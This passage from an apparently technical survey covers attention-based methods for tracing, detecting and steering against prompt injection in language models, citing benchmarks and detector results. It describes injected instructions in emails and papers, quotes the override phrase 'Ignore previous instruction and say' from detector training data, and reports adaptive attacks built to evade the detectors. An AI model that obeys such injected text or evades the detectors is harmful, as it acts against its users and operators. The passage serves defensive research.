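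With coefficients of 0 and 1, the scores of the passages left in the prompt add up to 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 in the four cases. These sums correlate perfectly with the log-odds, so training would produce coefficients in this ratio. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. The injected line now ranks first, with four times the score of the notice, and removing it also has four times the effect.

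With plain averaging, the sums are 0.55, 0.25, 0.30 and 0, and their correlation with the log-odds is about 0.81. That seems high for a method that ranks the passages in the wrong order, but it is mostly due to both methods correctly predicting that removing everything has a large effect. A security analyst who needs to identify the injected line should therefore check the ranking as well as the correlation.

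We can't tell from three ablations of a single prompt whether head D is generally informative. The coefficients are useful only if they also work on prompts that weren't used in training.

### How close AT2 comes to repeated ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on news summaries and question answering, with 400 new examples from each dataset. In one test they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the other they removed random selections of text and checked whether the scores correctly ranked these removals by their effects.

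The researchers compared AT2 with plain averaging, with gradients and with a statistical model fitted separately to each answer using 32 to 256 ablations. AT2 consistently beat averaging and gradients. It performed about as well as the separate models fitted with many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. It also worked on a small reasoning model, where the researchers traced the final answer to both the supplied text and the model's own intermediate reasoning.

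AT2 is also much faster for each new answer. It took less than half the time of a single model run, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights, while repeated ablation needed at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, so it takes less computation overall once an analyst has about 2,000 answers to examine. For a single incident, running the ablations would take less.

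The researchers also tried using the scores to improve answers. They gave Llama and Phi questions that required facts from two passages among several, then kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked again. Selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than selecting them by averaging or by 32 ablations per answer. This suggests that the scores identify useful text, though a passage can be useful to the model without having produced its first answer.

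These tests favour AT2 in one respect, because they define influence by the same kind of ablation used to train it. They also contain no injected instructions, so they don't show how well AT2 handles text that makes the answer less likely.

### Tracing an injected instruction

*AttnTrace* applies attention to this security problem. Its method, also called AttnTrace, starts with an output already known to be malicious or wrong and looks for the passages that caused it. It corrects the plain average in two ways, without learning coefficients for the heads.

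The first correction changes how attention is averaged over tokens. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops, and the weights on the remaining tokens are noisy. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the five tokens with the highest attention in each passage. The paper suggests that the model uses these tokens to collect information from the sentence around them. If so, attention on a full stop can rightly count as attention to the injected instruction around it.

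The second correction deals with repetition. If an attacker plants several passages that each call for the same output, the model may divide its attention between them. In the simplest case, $m$ tokens have identical keys, so the softmax gives them equal weights and none can receive more than $1/m$ of a head's attention. With five such tokens, the limit is 0.2 each. AttnTrace reduces this effect by computing attention scores on a random 40% of the passages, repeating this 30 times, and averaging each passage's scores over the samples. If there are five malicious passages, each sample contains two of them on average.

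The paper tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B against two kinds of attack. In the injection tests, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a document of 10,000 to 18,000 words, which they divided into 100-word passages. In the other tests, the model received 50 passages retrieved from a database in which five passages contained false information designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Each method selected five passages as the most responsible for the output, and precision is the fraction of those that were malicious. The ranges cover three datasets for each attack.

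| Method | Precision, injected instructions | Seconds per answer | Precision, false information | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.72–0.81 | 1.9–3.3 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.7–0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 2.5–4.0 | 0.60–0.66 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Random ablations fitted to each answer | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
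| Testing each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4.0–5.4 | 0.74–0.87 | 1.8–2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

TracLLM, an earlier method from the same research group, searches a long context by testing many selections of passages. AttnTrace was more accurate than TracLLM on false information, about equal or slightly better on injected instructions, and roughly 15 to 19 times faster.

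For the injected instructions, however, a much simpler method that doesn't use attention weights was nearly as accurate as AttnTrace and several times faster. It gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the malicious output. This worked because each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the output by itself.

Removing one passage at a time failed for the same reason. If the text contains five copies of an instruction and we delete one, the model can still produce the same output from the other four, so the deleted copy seems unimportant. This test was also much slower than the other, because the model had to process the rest of the long document after each deletion.

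AttnTrace has a clearer advantage when several passages jointly produce the output. In tests with two such malicious passages, it found 98% of the injected instructions and 99% of the false passages. TracLLM found 98% and 91%, and took about 16 to 19 times as long. Testing each passage separately can miss such attacks, because neither passage may have much effect without the other.

The paper also tests AttnTrace by removing the passages it ranks highest. With three copies of a malicious instruction in the document, removing the top five passages cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. Removing five random passages would rarely have had this effect, since a document of about 11,000 words contains more than 100 passages. This is good evidence that AttnTrace identifies text that affects the model's output.

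### Attribution without the original model's attention

Companies that sell access to the most capable models usually don't reveal the models' attention weights. *AttnTrace* therefore also used Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs from closed models, including GPT-5. It gave Llama the original prompt and the closed model's output, then read Llama's attention weights. Removing the five highest-ranked passages reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

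In another case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of a scientific paper with a hidden instruction for language models to recommend acceptance. AttnTrace used Llama's attention to search the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds and gave its highest score to the passage with the hidden instruction.

These results are useful to an investigator, but they don't measure attention inside GPT-5 or GPT-4o-mini. The Llama model identified text that fitted the output well enough to matter to another model too. An investigator can therefore attribute an output correctly without knowing or learning how the original model reached its answer.

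An attacker might try to write an instruction that works without receiving much attention. The researchers tried this by automatically searching for words that, when placed before or after the malicious text, would make the target output likely while keeping the average attention to that text low. They found none that did both well enough to evade AttnTrace, which identified the malicious passage in every successful attack.

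This was a strong test in some ways, as the attacker had full access to the model and needed to lower attention in only one layer. But the attacker minimised the average attention over all the tokens in the malicious text, while AttnTrace uses only the five tokens with the highest attention. An attack aimed directly at those five might do better. Earlier experiments by Pruthi and colleagues also show that someone who can retrain the model can hide influence from attention far more freely than someone who can only choose the words.

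### Where calibration can fail

A limited form of the attribution claim has good support. Attention can be a lower-compute substitute for ablation once someone has calibrated it against ablation, or at least checked it against text known to be responsible, on the same model and similar tasks. The raw average doesn't meet this standard.

Calibration can fail when the task changes. In *AttnTrace*, AT2 beat plain averaging on all three sets of injected instructions but did much worse than averaging on all three sets of false information. On one of those, its precision was 0.66, compared with 0.87 for averaging. *AttnTrace* suggests that different heads matter for different tasks and that attention was dispersed among the malicious passages. Dispersion can't be the whole explanation, since it affects plain averaging too. The result also conflicts with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that coefficients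 trained on general examples worked almost as well as those trained for the task.

The comparison comes from the developers of AttnTrace, who ran AT2 with its default settings. Retraining AT2 on the attacks might have improved its results. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a test of AttnTrace, so its advantage over AT2 is less certain than it looks in the table.

Conflicting instructions pose a more basic problem for AT2, because it multiplies all of a head's attention weights by the same coefficient. In the French and English example, head A put a weight of 0.2 on the English instruction, which contributed +0.8 to the English answer, and a weight of 0.5 on the French instruction, which contributed −0.5. Multiplying two positive weights by the same coefficient can't give scores with opposite signs. Other heads might compensate, but the method doesn't guarantee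 it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" a probability of 0.4 probably attends to text relevant to both words, although it will produce only one. Similarly, a model that is almost equally likely to begin in French or English may attend strongly to both instructions. The instruction it doesn't follow could then get a high score even though that instruction made the answer less likely.

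They also acknowledge that AT2 doesn't account for interactions between pieces of text. Suppose one sentence on a web page tells an assistant to follow the command in the footer, and the footer tells it to forward an email. Removing either sentence stops the attack, and removing both has no further effect. But AT2 predicts the effect of removing both by adding their separate scores, so it tends to overestimate that effect.

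Finally, removing text can be a misleading standard when the model already knows what the text contains. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four attribution methods, including TracLLM, that measure how the output changes when the context changes. They compared each method's rankings of the same passages before and after training a model on part of the material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some disagreement is expected, since training changes more about the model than what it knows. But a passage that supports an answer can also score near zero after such training because the model would now give the same answer without it.

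The same could happen with instructions. A system prompt may forbid an assistant to reveal passwords, but the assistant may have learned to refuse during training, in which case deleting the rule doesn't change its answer. A low score for the rule is correct if the analyst wants to know whether including it in the prompt changed the answer. But if many of the ablations used for calibration involve such rules, AT2 may learn to ignore heads that are important for following unfamiliar rules, such as a company's instruction to answer only in English.

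An analyst investigating one suspicious answer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using attention to shortlist passages, then removing them and running the model again. This usually takes only a few more runs. If the answer doesn't change, the analyst should look for other copies of the instruction and consider whether the model would have given that answer anyway.

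## Attention Tracker: detecting injected instructions from shifts in attention

A company that runs an email assistant would rather catch an injected instruction before the assistant acts on it than trace a suspicious answer afterward. At that stage there is no output to trace, and there is little time to delete passages and rerun the model. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) proposed watching a few attention heads while the model reads the prompt, and rejecting the input if their attention moves away from the original instruction. Several other groups have since tested the detector, also called Attention Tracker, on their own data, and their results are some of the best available evidence on whether attention predicts which instruction the model follows.

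### The distraction effect

For each head, Attention Tracker adds up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to all the tokens of the original instruction.

In one example, Hung and colleagues instructed a model to correct the grammar of a text. When the text was ordinary prose, certain heads put much of their attention weight on that instruction. In another version, the text contained a fake message that the correction was complete, followed by an order to ignore previous instructions and check for spam. Much of the weight then moved to the new order. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect. Many heads don't show it, and those that show it most clearly are mostly in the first few layers or the middle layers.

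Hung and colleagues attribute models' obedience to injected instructions to the distraction effect. To support this, they compared several kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. The simplest added a bare instruction to the data, while the most elaborate combined line breaks, a fake completed answer and an order to ignore everything before it. The kinds of attack that succeeded more often left less attention on the original instruction, summed over all heads.

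This is a correlation across a handful of attack types, so it doesn't show that attention separates the individual attempts that succeed from those that fail. The more elaborate attacks also add more text, which could explain some of the drop by spreading attention over more tokens. Hung and colleagues didn't disable the distracted heads, or restore their attention, to see whether the model would return to its original task. Their results are evidence that the shift is predictive, but they don't establish whether it causes the model to obey the injected instruction.

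### Choosing heads and computing the focus score

To find the heads that show the effect, Hung and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences. They gave the model the instruction "Say" followed by a random word, with one of these sentences as the data. They then made an attacked version of each sentence by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say" and another word. For each head, they calculated

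$$\text{selection score} = (\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\,\sigma_A)$$

Here $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction on normal data, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the same for attacked data. The detector keeps a head only if its selection score is above zero. With the default $k = 4$, the head's mean attention must therefore be lower on attacked data by more than $4\sigma_N + 4\sigma_A$.

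The paper defines attention to the instruction as the total weight on its tokens. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that the published code instead uses a share, which is the focus score:

$$F_h = \frac{\text{attention to the instruction}}{\text{attention to the instruction} + \text{attention to the data}}$$

The table applies the selection rule to focus scores from four imaginary heads.

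| Head | Normal data: mean (standard deviation) | Attacked data: mean (standard deviation) | Selection score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.05) | +0.14 | Yes |
| F | 0.70 (0.10) | 0.40 (0.08) | −0.42 | No |
| G | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.03) | +0.05 | Yes |
| H | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.75 (0.03) | −0.59 | No |

Head F loses a lot of focus on the instruction under attack, but its scores vary too much for the rule to keep it. Head H separates normal from attacked data very well, but the rule discards it because its focus rises under attack.

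Now suppose a system prompt asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an order to forward its owner's messages. At the last token, head E puts 0.24 of its attention on the system prompt's instruction, 0.36 on the email and 0.40 on other tokens, including an attention sink. Its focus score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.36) = 0.40. Head G puts 0.15 on the instruction and 0.35 on the email, so its focus score is 0.30. The detector averages the two scores to get 0.35, so it rejects the email if the threshold is 0.5.

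One advantage of using a share is that it excludes the attention sink. If the sink and other tokens took 0.70 of head E's attention instead of 0.40, and the rest shrank in proportion, the total weight on the instruction would halve but the focus score would stay at 0.40.

Selecting heads improves detection substantially. In Llama-3-8B, averaging over every head gave an AUROC of 0.821 on one test set. With $k = 4$, the detector kept 0.3% of the heads, or about three of 1,024, and the AUROC rose to 0.986. With $k = 5$, it kept roughly one head, and the AUROC fell to 0.869. This agrees with the attribution results, where a plain average also obscured the signal from the informative heads.

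### Near-perfect results on short prompts

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using two test sets. The first, Open-Prompt-Injection, inserts competing tasks into the data for ordinary tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. The detector's AUROC on it was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model. The second is a public collection of injections from the company deepset, on which the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99.

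None of the other detectors did well on both test sets. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta, scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection but 0.75 on deepset. A classifier from the security company Protect AI scored 0.69 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.90 on deepset. Asking the model whether the text was safe gave scores between 0.49 and 0.92, depending on the model and the test set. Attention Tracker also needs no extra run of the model, since the model computes the attention weights anyway.

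Hung and colleagues described the method as training-free and found that roughly the same heads reacted most strongly in all three datasets they compared. When they gave Llama-3-8B longer data, the focus score fell, but so slowly that they concluded length had minimal impact. If both findings held generally, a company could choose the heads once, on 30 artificial sentences, and use the detector anywhere.

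### The retest on agents

Amelia Kawasaki of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and Stefan Lee of Oregon State University published a test of this in October 2026. HiddenLayer sponsored the research. They were interested in agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent may read a long bank statement or a channel of workplace messages to complete a short request, and an attacker may have written part of what the agent reads.

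They tested the same five models as Hung and colleagues on four test sets: deepset; LLMail-Inject, which has attacks on a simulated email assistant; InjecAgent, which has short responses from various tools; and the banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in realistic environments. For AgentDojo, they treated the user's request as the instruction and the tool's output as the data.

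The paper also reports results for another way of combining the heads, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one its own weight. The table shows AUROCs for AttnDA and Attention Tracker, averaged over the five models.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, fitted on artificial sentences | AttnDA, fitted on artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, fitted on the same kind of data | AttnDA, fitted on the same kind of data |
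|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

With heads chosen on artificial sentences, Attention Tracker worked as well as before on deepset, but its average score on AgentDojo was barely better than chance. The AgentDojo scores varied widely between models. Gemma 2 9B still reached 0.83, while Qwen2-1.5B scored 0.39, meaning the detector usually rated a harmless input as more suspicious than an attack.

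Kawasaki and Lee blame the length and structure of the tool outputs. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped, but on deepset the harmless prompts had clearly higher scores. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hung and colleagues' finding about length. They lengthened the data while keeping the same instruction, whereas AgentDojo and deepset prompts differ in much more than length. The retest didn't vary length and structure separately, so we can't tell which of them caused the overlap.

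Two errors in the original code can't explain the difference. Most of these models expect a special token at the start of the text, and the code inserted it twice, which shifted all the later tokens by one place. The code also counted the instruction and the data as one token longer than they were. As a result, it summed attention over slightly wrong parts of the prompt. Kawasaki and Lee corrected both errors before running their tests. Four of the five models then had the same AUROC on deepset as in the original paper, and Llama-3-8B scored 0.92 instead of 0.99.

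### Heads that attend more to the user under attack

AttnDA is a version of Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from 1936. Apart from a small term that keeps the result stable, the weight of each head is

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

The classifier multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. A higher total means an attack is more likely. A head's weight is larger in magnitude if its average focus changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise. The weight is negative if focus on the instruction falls under attack and positive if it rises.

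In the example with four heads, head E gets a weight of about −122, F about −18 and G about −192. Head H, which Attention Tracker discards, gets about +194, which is slightly larger in magnitude than any of the other weights.

Heads like H were common on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads had positive weights, so on average they gave relatively more attention to the user's instruction when an attack was present. This is the reverse of the distraction effect. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, nearly all the weights were negative. Attention Tracker can't use the reversed heads, even when it has AgentDojo examples to learn from, which probably explains much of the gap between 0.62 and 0.94.

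These results show that the attention weights still contained information about the attack, but in a different pattern. The failure therefore can't be explained by long tool outputs hiding all trace of it. Someone who assumed that an attack always draws attention away from the legitimate instruction would have misread many of the heads.

However, the AgentDojo tests used only 51 examples, because the researchers ran short of GPU memory. They divided these between fitting and testing, and Qwen2-1.5B alone has 336 heads to weight. When they repeatedly resampled the AgentDojo training data, about a quarter of the heads in this model didn't keep a stable sign, so 41.7% is approximate. Resampling the test cases gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for the AUROC of 0.94. This interval is well above 0.62, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from fitting the classifier on so few examples.

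AttnDA's performance depends on which examples it is fitted on. When Kawasaki and Lee fitted it on any of the other three test sets, it reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. Fitting it on AgentDojo and testing it elsewhere worked better, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86. One possible reason for the difference is that, on deepset and LLMail-Inject, almost every head loses focus. Many different weightings can detect a change that widespread, including one fitted on AgentDojo, but a weighting that relies on every head losing focus will fail where many heads gain it.

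More complex classifiers don't seem to detect injections more reliably. In Qwen2-1.5B, a version of AttnDA that also modelled the correlations between heads scored 0.92 on AgentDojo, slightly better than the simple version's 0.88. But it scored only 0.51 on LLMail-Inject and 0.41 on InjecAgent, where the simple version scored 0.86 and 0.84. A classifier that used the final layer's activations instead of the attention weights did well on familiar data but averaged only 0.58 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that attention may transfer better because it contains less information about the particular words in a prompt, but the reason may simply be that there are fewer numbers to fit.

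### An instruction, a conflict or a successful attack

All the AUROCs so far measure how well a detector can tell that an injection is present, not whether the model obeyed it. A detector might respond to any instruction in the data, only to instructions that conflict with what the user or developer wants, or only to attacks that are going to succeed. For example, a page of discount codes may tell shoppers to enter a code at checkout, which is an instruction but not an attack. Another page may tell the assistant to forward its owner's email, which is an attack but fails if the assistant ignores it.

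One of Hung and colleagues' own checks suggests that Attention Tracker mostly responds to the presence of an instruction. The deepset collection contains no original instructions, so they had to supply one, normally "Say xxxxxx". They also tried other sentences, and "today is tuesday" gave an AUROC of 0.965. That sentence doesn't ask for anything, so the injected text couldn't conflict with it, and the detector's success on deepset therefore can't depend on recognising a conflict.

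Jia and colleagues designed AlignSentinel to detect conflicts between instructions. It sorts inputs into those that contradict the higher-priority instruction, those that contain a compatible instruction, and those that do neither. In one example, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops. The user asks for a function that tests whether a number is prime, then adds either that the code may include infinite loops or that it must not contain them. Both additions concern infinite loops and differ mainly in whether they contradict the system prompt, so a detector can't tell them apart just by noticing that the user has added an instruction.

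AlignSentinel trains a small neural network to classify the attention from the suspect input to the higher-priority instruction. One version first averages the attention over all pairs of tokens, as in the maps described earlier. The other processes each pair separately before averaging, which preserves more detail.

On Jia and colleagues' benchmark, both versions missed at most 1% of the conflicting inputs to Qwen3-8B and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the others. Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of the conflicting user messages, depending on the subject area, but raised almost no false alarms. It did better on tool responses, missing 1% to 49%.

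Part of this difference may come from a badly placed threshold. A detector that misses most attacks but rarely raises false alarms might catch more with a different threshold, and Jia and colleagues reported error rates at one setting rather than AUROCs. They also trained AlignSentinel on examples from the same benchmark, most of them written by GPT-4o, while Attention Tracker used its usual artificial sentences. On IHEval, a separate benchmark of instruction conflicts, the more detailed version of AlignSentinel missed 4% to 10% of conflicting user instructions. This is still a good result and suggests that attention patterns contain information about whether two instructions conflict.

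A conflict doesn't always lead to a successful attack. Qin, Zhu and colleagues studied the difference between the two directly in *BASIS* (August 2026). They tested six open models, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on four tasks: judging sentiment, translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. Each attack told the model to output a fixed phrase, such as "haha pwned!" or "the quick brown fox". The researchers ran the model on every attack and checked whether it produced the phrase.

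Attention Tracker detected the presence of these injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 for all six models. But when judging sentiment, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks with the plainest prompt and all 500 with the two most defensive prompts. Attention Tracker rejected every attack the model resisted, so a company using it this way would have blocked hundreds of inputs that the model could have handled safely.

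BASIS, Qin and colleagues' detector, calculates the focus score of every head and feeds the scores to two linear probes, classifiers that combine them using learned weights. One probe estimates whether an injection is present. The other, trained only on attacks, estimates whether the model will obey the injected instruction. BASIS rejects an input only if both estimates are high enough. In the sentiment test with Qwen3-8B, it rejected between 0% and 12.4% of the attacks that the model resisted, depending on the prompt. The successful attacks it let through were never more than 3.8% of all attacks.

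The success probe separated successful attacks from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.953. When Qin and colleagues used the presence estimate for this instead, the AUROC was only 0.707. The two probes relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task, while the success probe typically used 100 to 300. For one task in Mistral-Nemo, the presence probe's heads were mostly in the early layers and the success probe's mostly in the middle and late ones. In Zeng and colleagues' French example, attention was also most concentrated in the later layers.

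This supports the predictive claim better than the original Attention Tracker results do, because Qin and colleagues recorded the outcome of each attack and tested the probes on attacks they hadn't used for training. The success probe also distinguished successful from failed attacks on the same prompt, so it wasn't only detecting which prompts were well defended. With one prompt for the sentiment task, 265 of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. BASIS stopped 246 of these and wrongly rejected about 9% of the 235 that failed.

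All the attacks came from 18 templates, so the probe may be recognising the types of attack that tend to work. A classifier trained on the same outcomes but given only the text might have done nearly as well. The study's text-based detectors don't provide this comparison because they detect whether an injection is present.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* provides independent evidence that Attention Tracker's suspicion scores are higher on average when an attack succeeds. On a Qwen model, the average score was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for unsuccessful ones. On a Gemma model, the averages were 0.771 and 0.522. Two detectors that look for an injection in other internal signals showed the opposite pattern and were better at identifying unsuccessful attacks. So even the few attention heads that Attention Tracker uses contain some information about whether an attack succeeds,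 but a threshold that catches every injection discards it.

These results still don't justify saying that the model follows whichever instruction receives more attention. About half of the weights in BASIS's success probe for Qwen3-8B were positive, and Qin and colleagues interpret heads with positive weights as attending relatively more to the original instruction when the attack succeeds. That interpretation is less secure than it is for AttnDA because the probe fits all its weights together, so a positive weight may only correct for the contributions of related heads. But if so many of the useful heads needed positive weights, the outcome depended on a pattern across many heads, and totaling the attention to each instruction would probably have lost much of that pattern.

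*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a similar total on jailbreaks, in which a user surrounds a harmful request with text designed to get past the model's safety training. The surrounding text consistently drew attention away from the request, but the shift was no different whether or not the model complied. As with injections, the shift indicated an attack, but here the total didn't predict at all whether the attack would succeed.

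The paper then reports interventions on individual heads. Slightly weakening their output or adjusting their attention had small and inconsistent effects, even for heads that mattered when removed entirely. Removing a chosen set of heads reduced compliance with harmful requests much more and left the answers to harmless ones mostly intact. The most useful criterion for choosing these heads was how much the size of their output changed, rather than where they attended. This suggests that a head can help determine the outcome without its attention weights showing how, though the results concern jailbreaks and may not apply to injected instructions.

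### Attackers who know about the detector

In most of these tests, the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Qin and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see BASIS's scores and search automatically for a string of characters that would make the attack succeed while keeping the predicted chance of success low. Of 50 attempts on one moderately defensive prompt, 45 (90%) would have succeeded without BASIS, compared with 10% of ordinary attacks on the same prompt. BASIS stopped 33 of the 45, so 12 of the 50 attempts (24%) got through.

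Jia and colleagues ran a similar attack on AlignSentinel with a different result. After the search, the detector missed 5% to 8% of the attacks on the three models tested, up from none. But the share of attacks that produced the attacker's answer fell from 41–49% to 17–20%, apparently because making the attacks look harmless also weakened their influence over the model.

The search ran for only 50 steps per attack, so a longer one might find a better compromise. Neither test shows that an attacker can't disguise the necessary attention pattern.

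### Who can use these detectors

The attention-based detectors in this section need the model's attention weights, which outside analysts of closed models usually can't access. Hung and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish summary figures, such as focus scores, without revealing the weights. An outside analyst would then have to trust the developer to choose the right heads and to separate instruction tokens from data tokens correctly.

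Even with full access, reading the attention weights takes extra time and memory. The fast software that normally runs these models never stores the complete table of weights. Kawasaki and Lee had to use a slower method that does, and for a prompt of 2,048 tokens their peak memory use rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. The table grows with the square of the prompt's length, so the problem is worst for agents that read long documents. Since the detectors of Hung, of Kawasaki and Lee, and of Qin all use only the weights at the last token, better software could avoid most of this overhead.

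An analyst without access to a model's attention weights could run the same prompt through an open model and inspect its attention, much as AttnTrace used Llama to trace the outputs of GPT-5. This could work well for detecting an instruction in the data, because the instruction is present whichever model reads it. It might also work for detecting a conflict between instructions.

It is much less promising for predicting whether an attack on the closed model will succeed, because success varies between models. With the plainest sentiment prompt in Qin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks, while Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, resisted 42. A detector that perfectly predicted which attacks would succeed against the smaller model would have missed hundreds that succeeded against the larger one.

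## Steering attention towards an instruction

Attention steering changes attention weights while the model runs, whereas detectors only read them. Steering tests whether attention helps determine which instruction a model follows. If it does, raising the weight on a system prompt should make the model obey it more often.

### Attention to the system prompt in long conversations

One reason to try steering is that chatbots tend to drift from their system prompts in long conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To check a given round, they replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that detects French.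 In 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other chatbot's.

Li and colleagues then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The share of attention that one head gave to the system prompt stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote an answer, then dropped sharply after the other party had spoken. Simple dilution would have produced a smooth decline as tokens were added.

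Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention, and they observed the two in different models. They then tested the connection with split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from $p$ to $p^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.1 becomes about 0.32.

Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompt more consistently, but lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in accuracy, it did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt during the conversation, but repetition worked better in later rounds and split-softmax in earlier ones. This is slight evidence against the theory that lost attention causes the drift, since the loss of attention should be worst in later rounds. But repetition also moves the instruction closer to the answer, which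 may help in other ways.

### The arithmetic of a boost

Most steering methods multiply the attention weights on a chosen span of text by some number $m$, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1. This is the same as adding $\log m$ to the span's scores before the softmax, because

$$m\,e^{s_t} = e^{s_t + \log m}$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. Multiplying by 5, for example, is the same as adding about 1.61.

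Suppose an instruction has a total attention weight of 0.1 and we boost it fivefold. Its weight becomes 0.5, the rest of the prompt still has 0.9, and the total is 1.4. After rescaling, the instruction has 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. Every other span loses about 29% of its share, so a user's question that had 0.30 now has 0.21. The boost therefore always takes attention from other text, which may be an attack or information the model needs.

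### Which heads, by how much and when

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which changes attention in only selected heads. In those heads, it multiplies the weight on all text outside the chosen span by 0.01, which is equivalent to boosting the span a hundredfold. To select the heads, the researchers steered each one separately on samples from four tasks and kept those that ranked highly on all four. In LLaMA-7B, steering between 50 and 100 heads worked best. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that this search takes about two hours, while its own method of selecting heads takes one or two minutes.

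Spotlight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, steers every head in every layer, but only when the span's share is below a target, normally 0.1. It multiplies the span's weight by the target divided by the current share. If the current share is $p$ and the target is $\tau$, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau - p}$$

This is always a little below the target, because the rescaling takes some of the boost back.

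*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* proposes InstABoost, which also steers every head in every layer, but multiplies the instruction's weight by the same number in all of them. The researchers choose a multiplier between 1 and 20 for each task. The table shows how the three methods would change an instruction's share of one head's attention, using a multiplier of 5 for InstABoost.

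| Share before steering | PASTA, in a selected head | Spotlight, target 0.1 | InstABoost, multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Spotlight most affects heads that hardly attend to the instruction, many of which probably serve another function. InstABoost barely changes those heads and instead strengthens heads that already attend to the instruction, so its developers think selecting heads is unnecessary.

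The size of the boost may also explain seemingly conflicting results from steering every head. When Zhang and colleagues applied PASTA to every head of LLaMA-7B, the model did worse on one task than it did without steering. Venkateswaran and Contractor, using Spotlight, found that steering every head of Llama 3.1 8B worked better than steering a single head or a single layer. The studies used different models and tasks, but they also boosted attention differently. PASTA multiplies the instruction's weight by 100 regardless of how much attention the instruction already has, while Spotlight stops once that attention reaches about 0.1.

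Venkateswaran and Contractor also report that adding to the scores works better than rescaling the finished weights to match the target. The equivalence above suggests that the size of the boost explains this too. With a target of 1.0, rescaling would leave no attention for the rest of the prompt, whereas Spotlight's formula would raise an instruction's share from 0.1 to only 0.53.

### Whether models follow the boosted instruction

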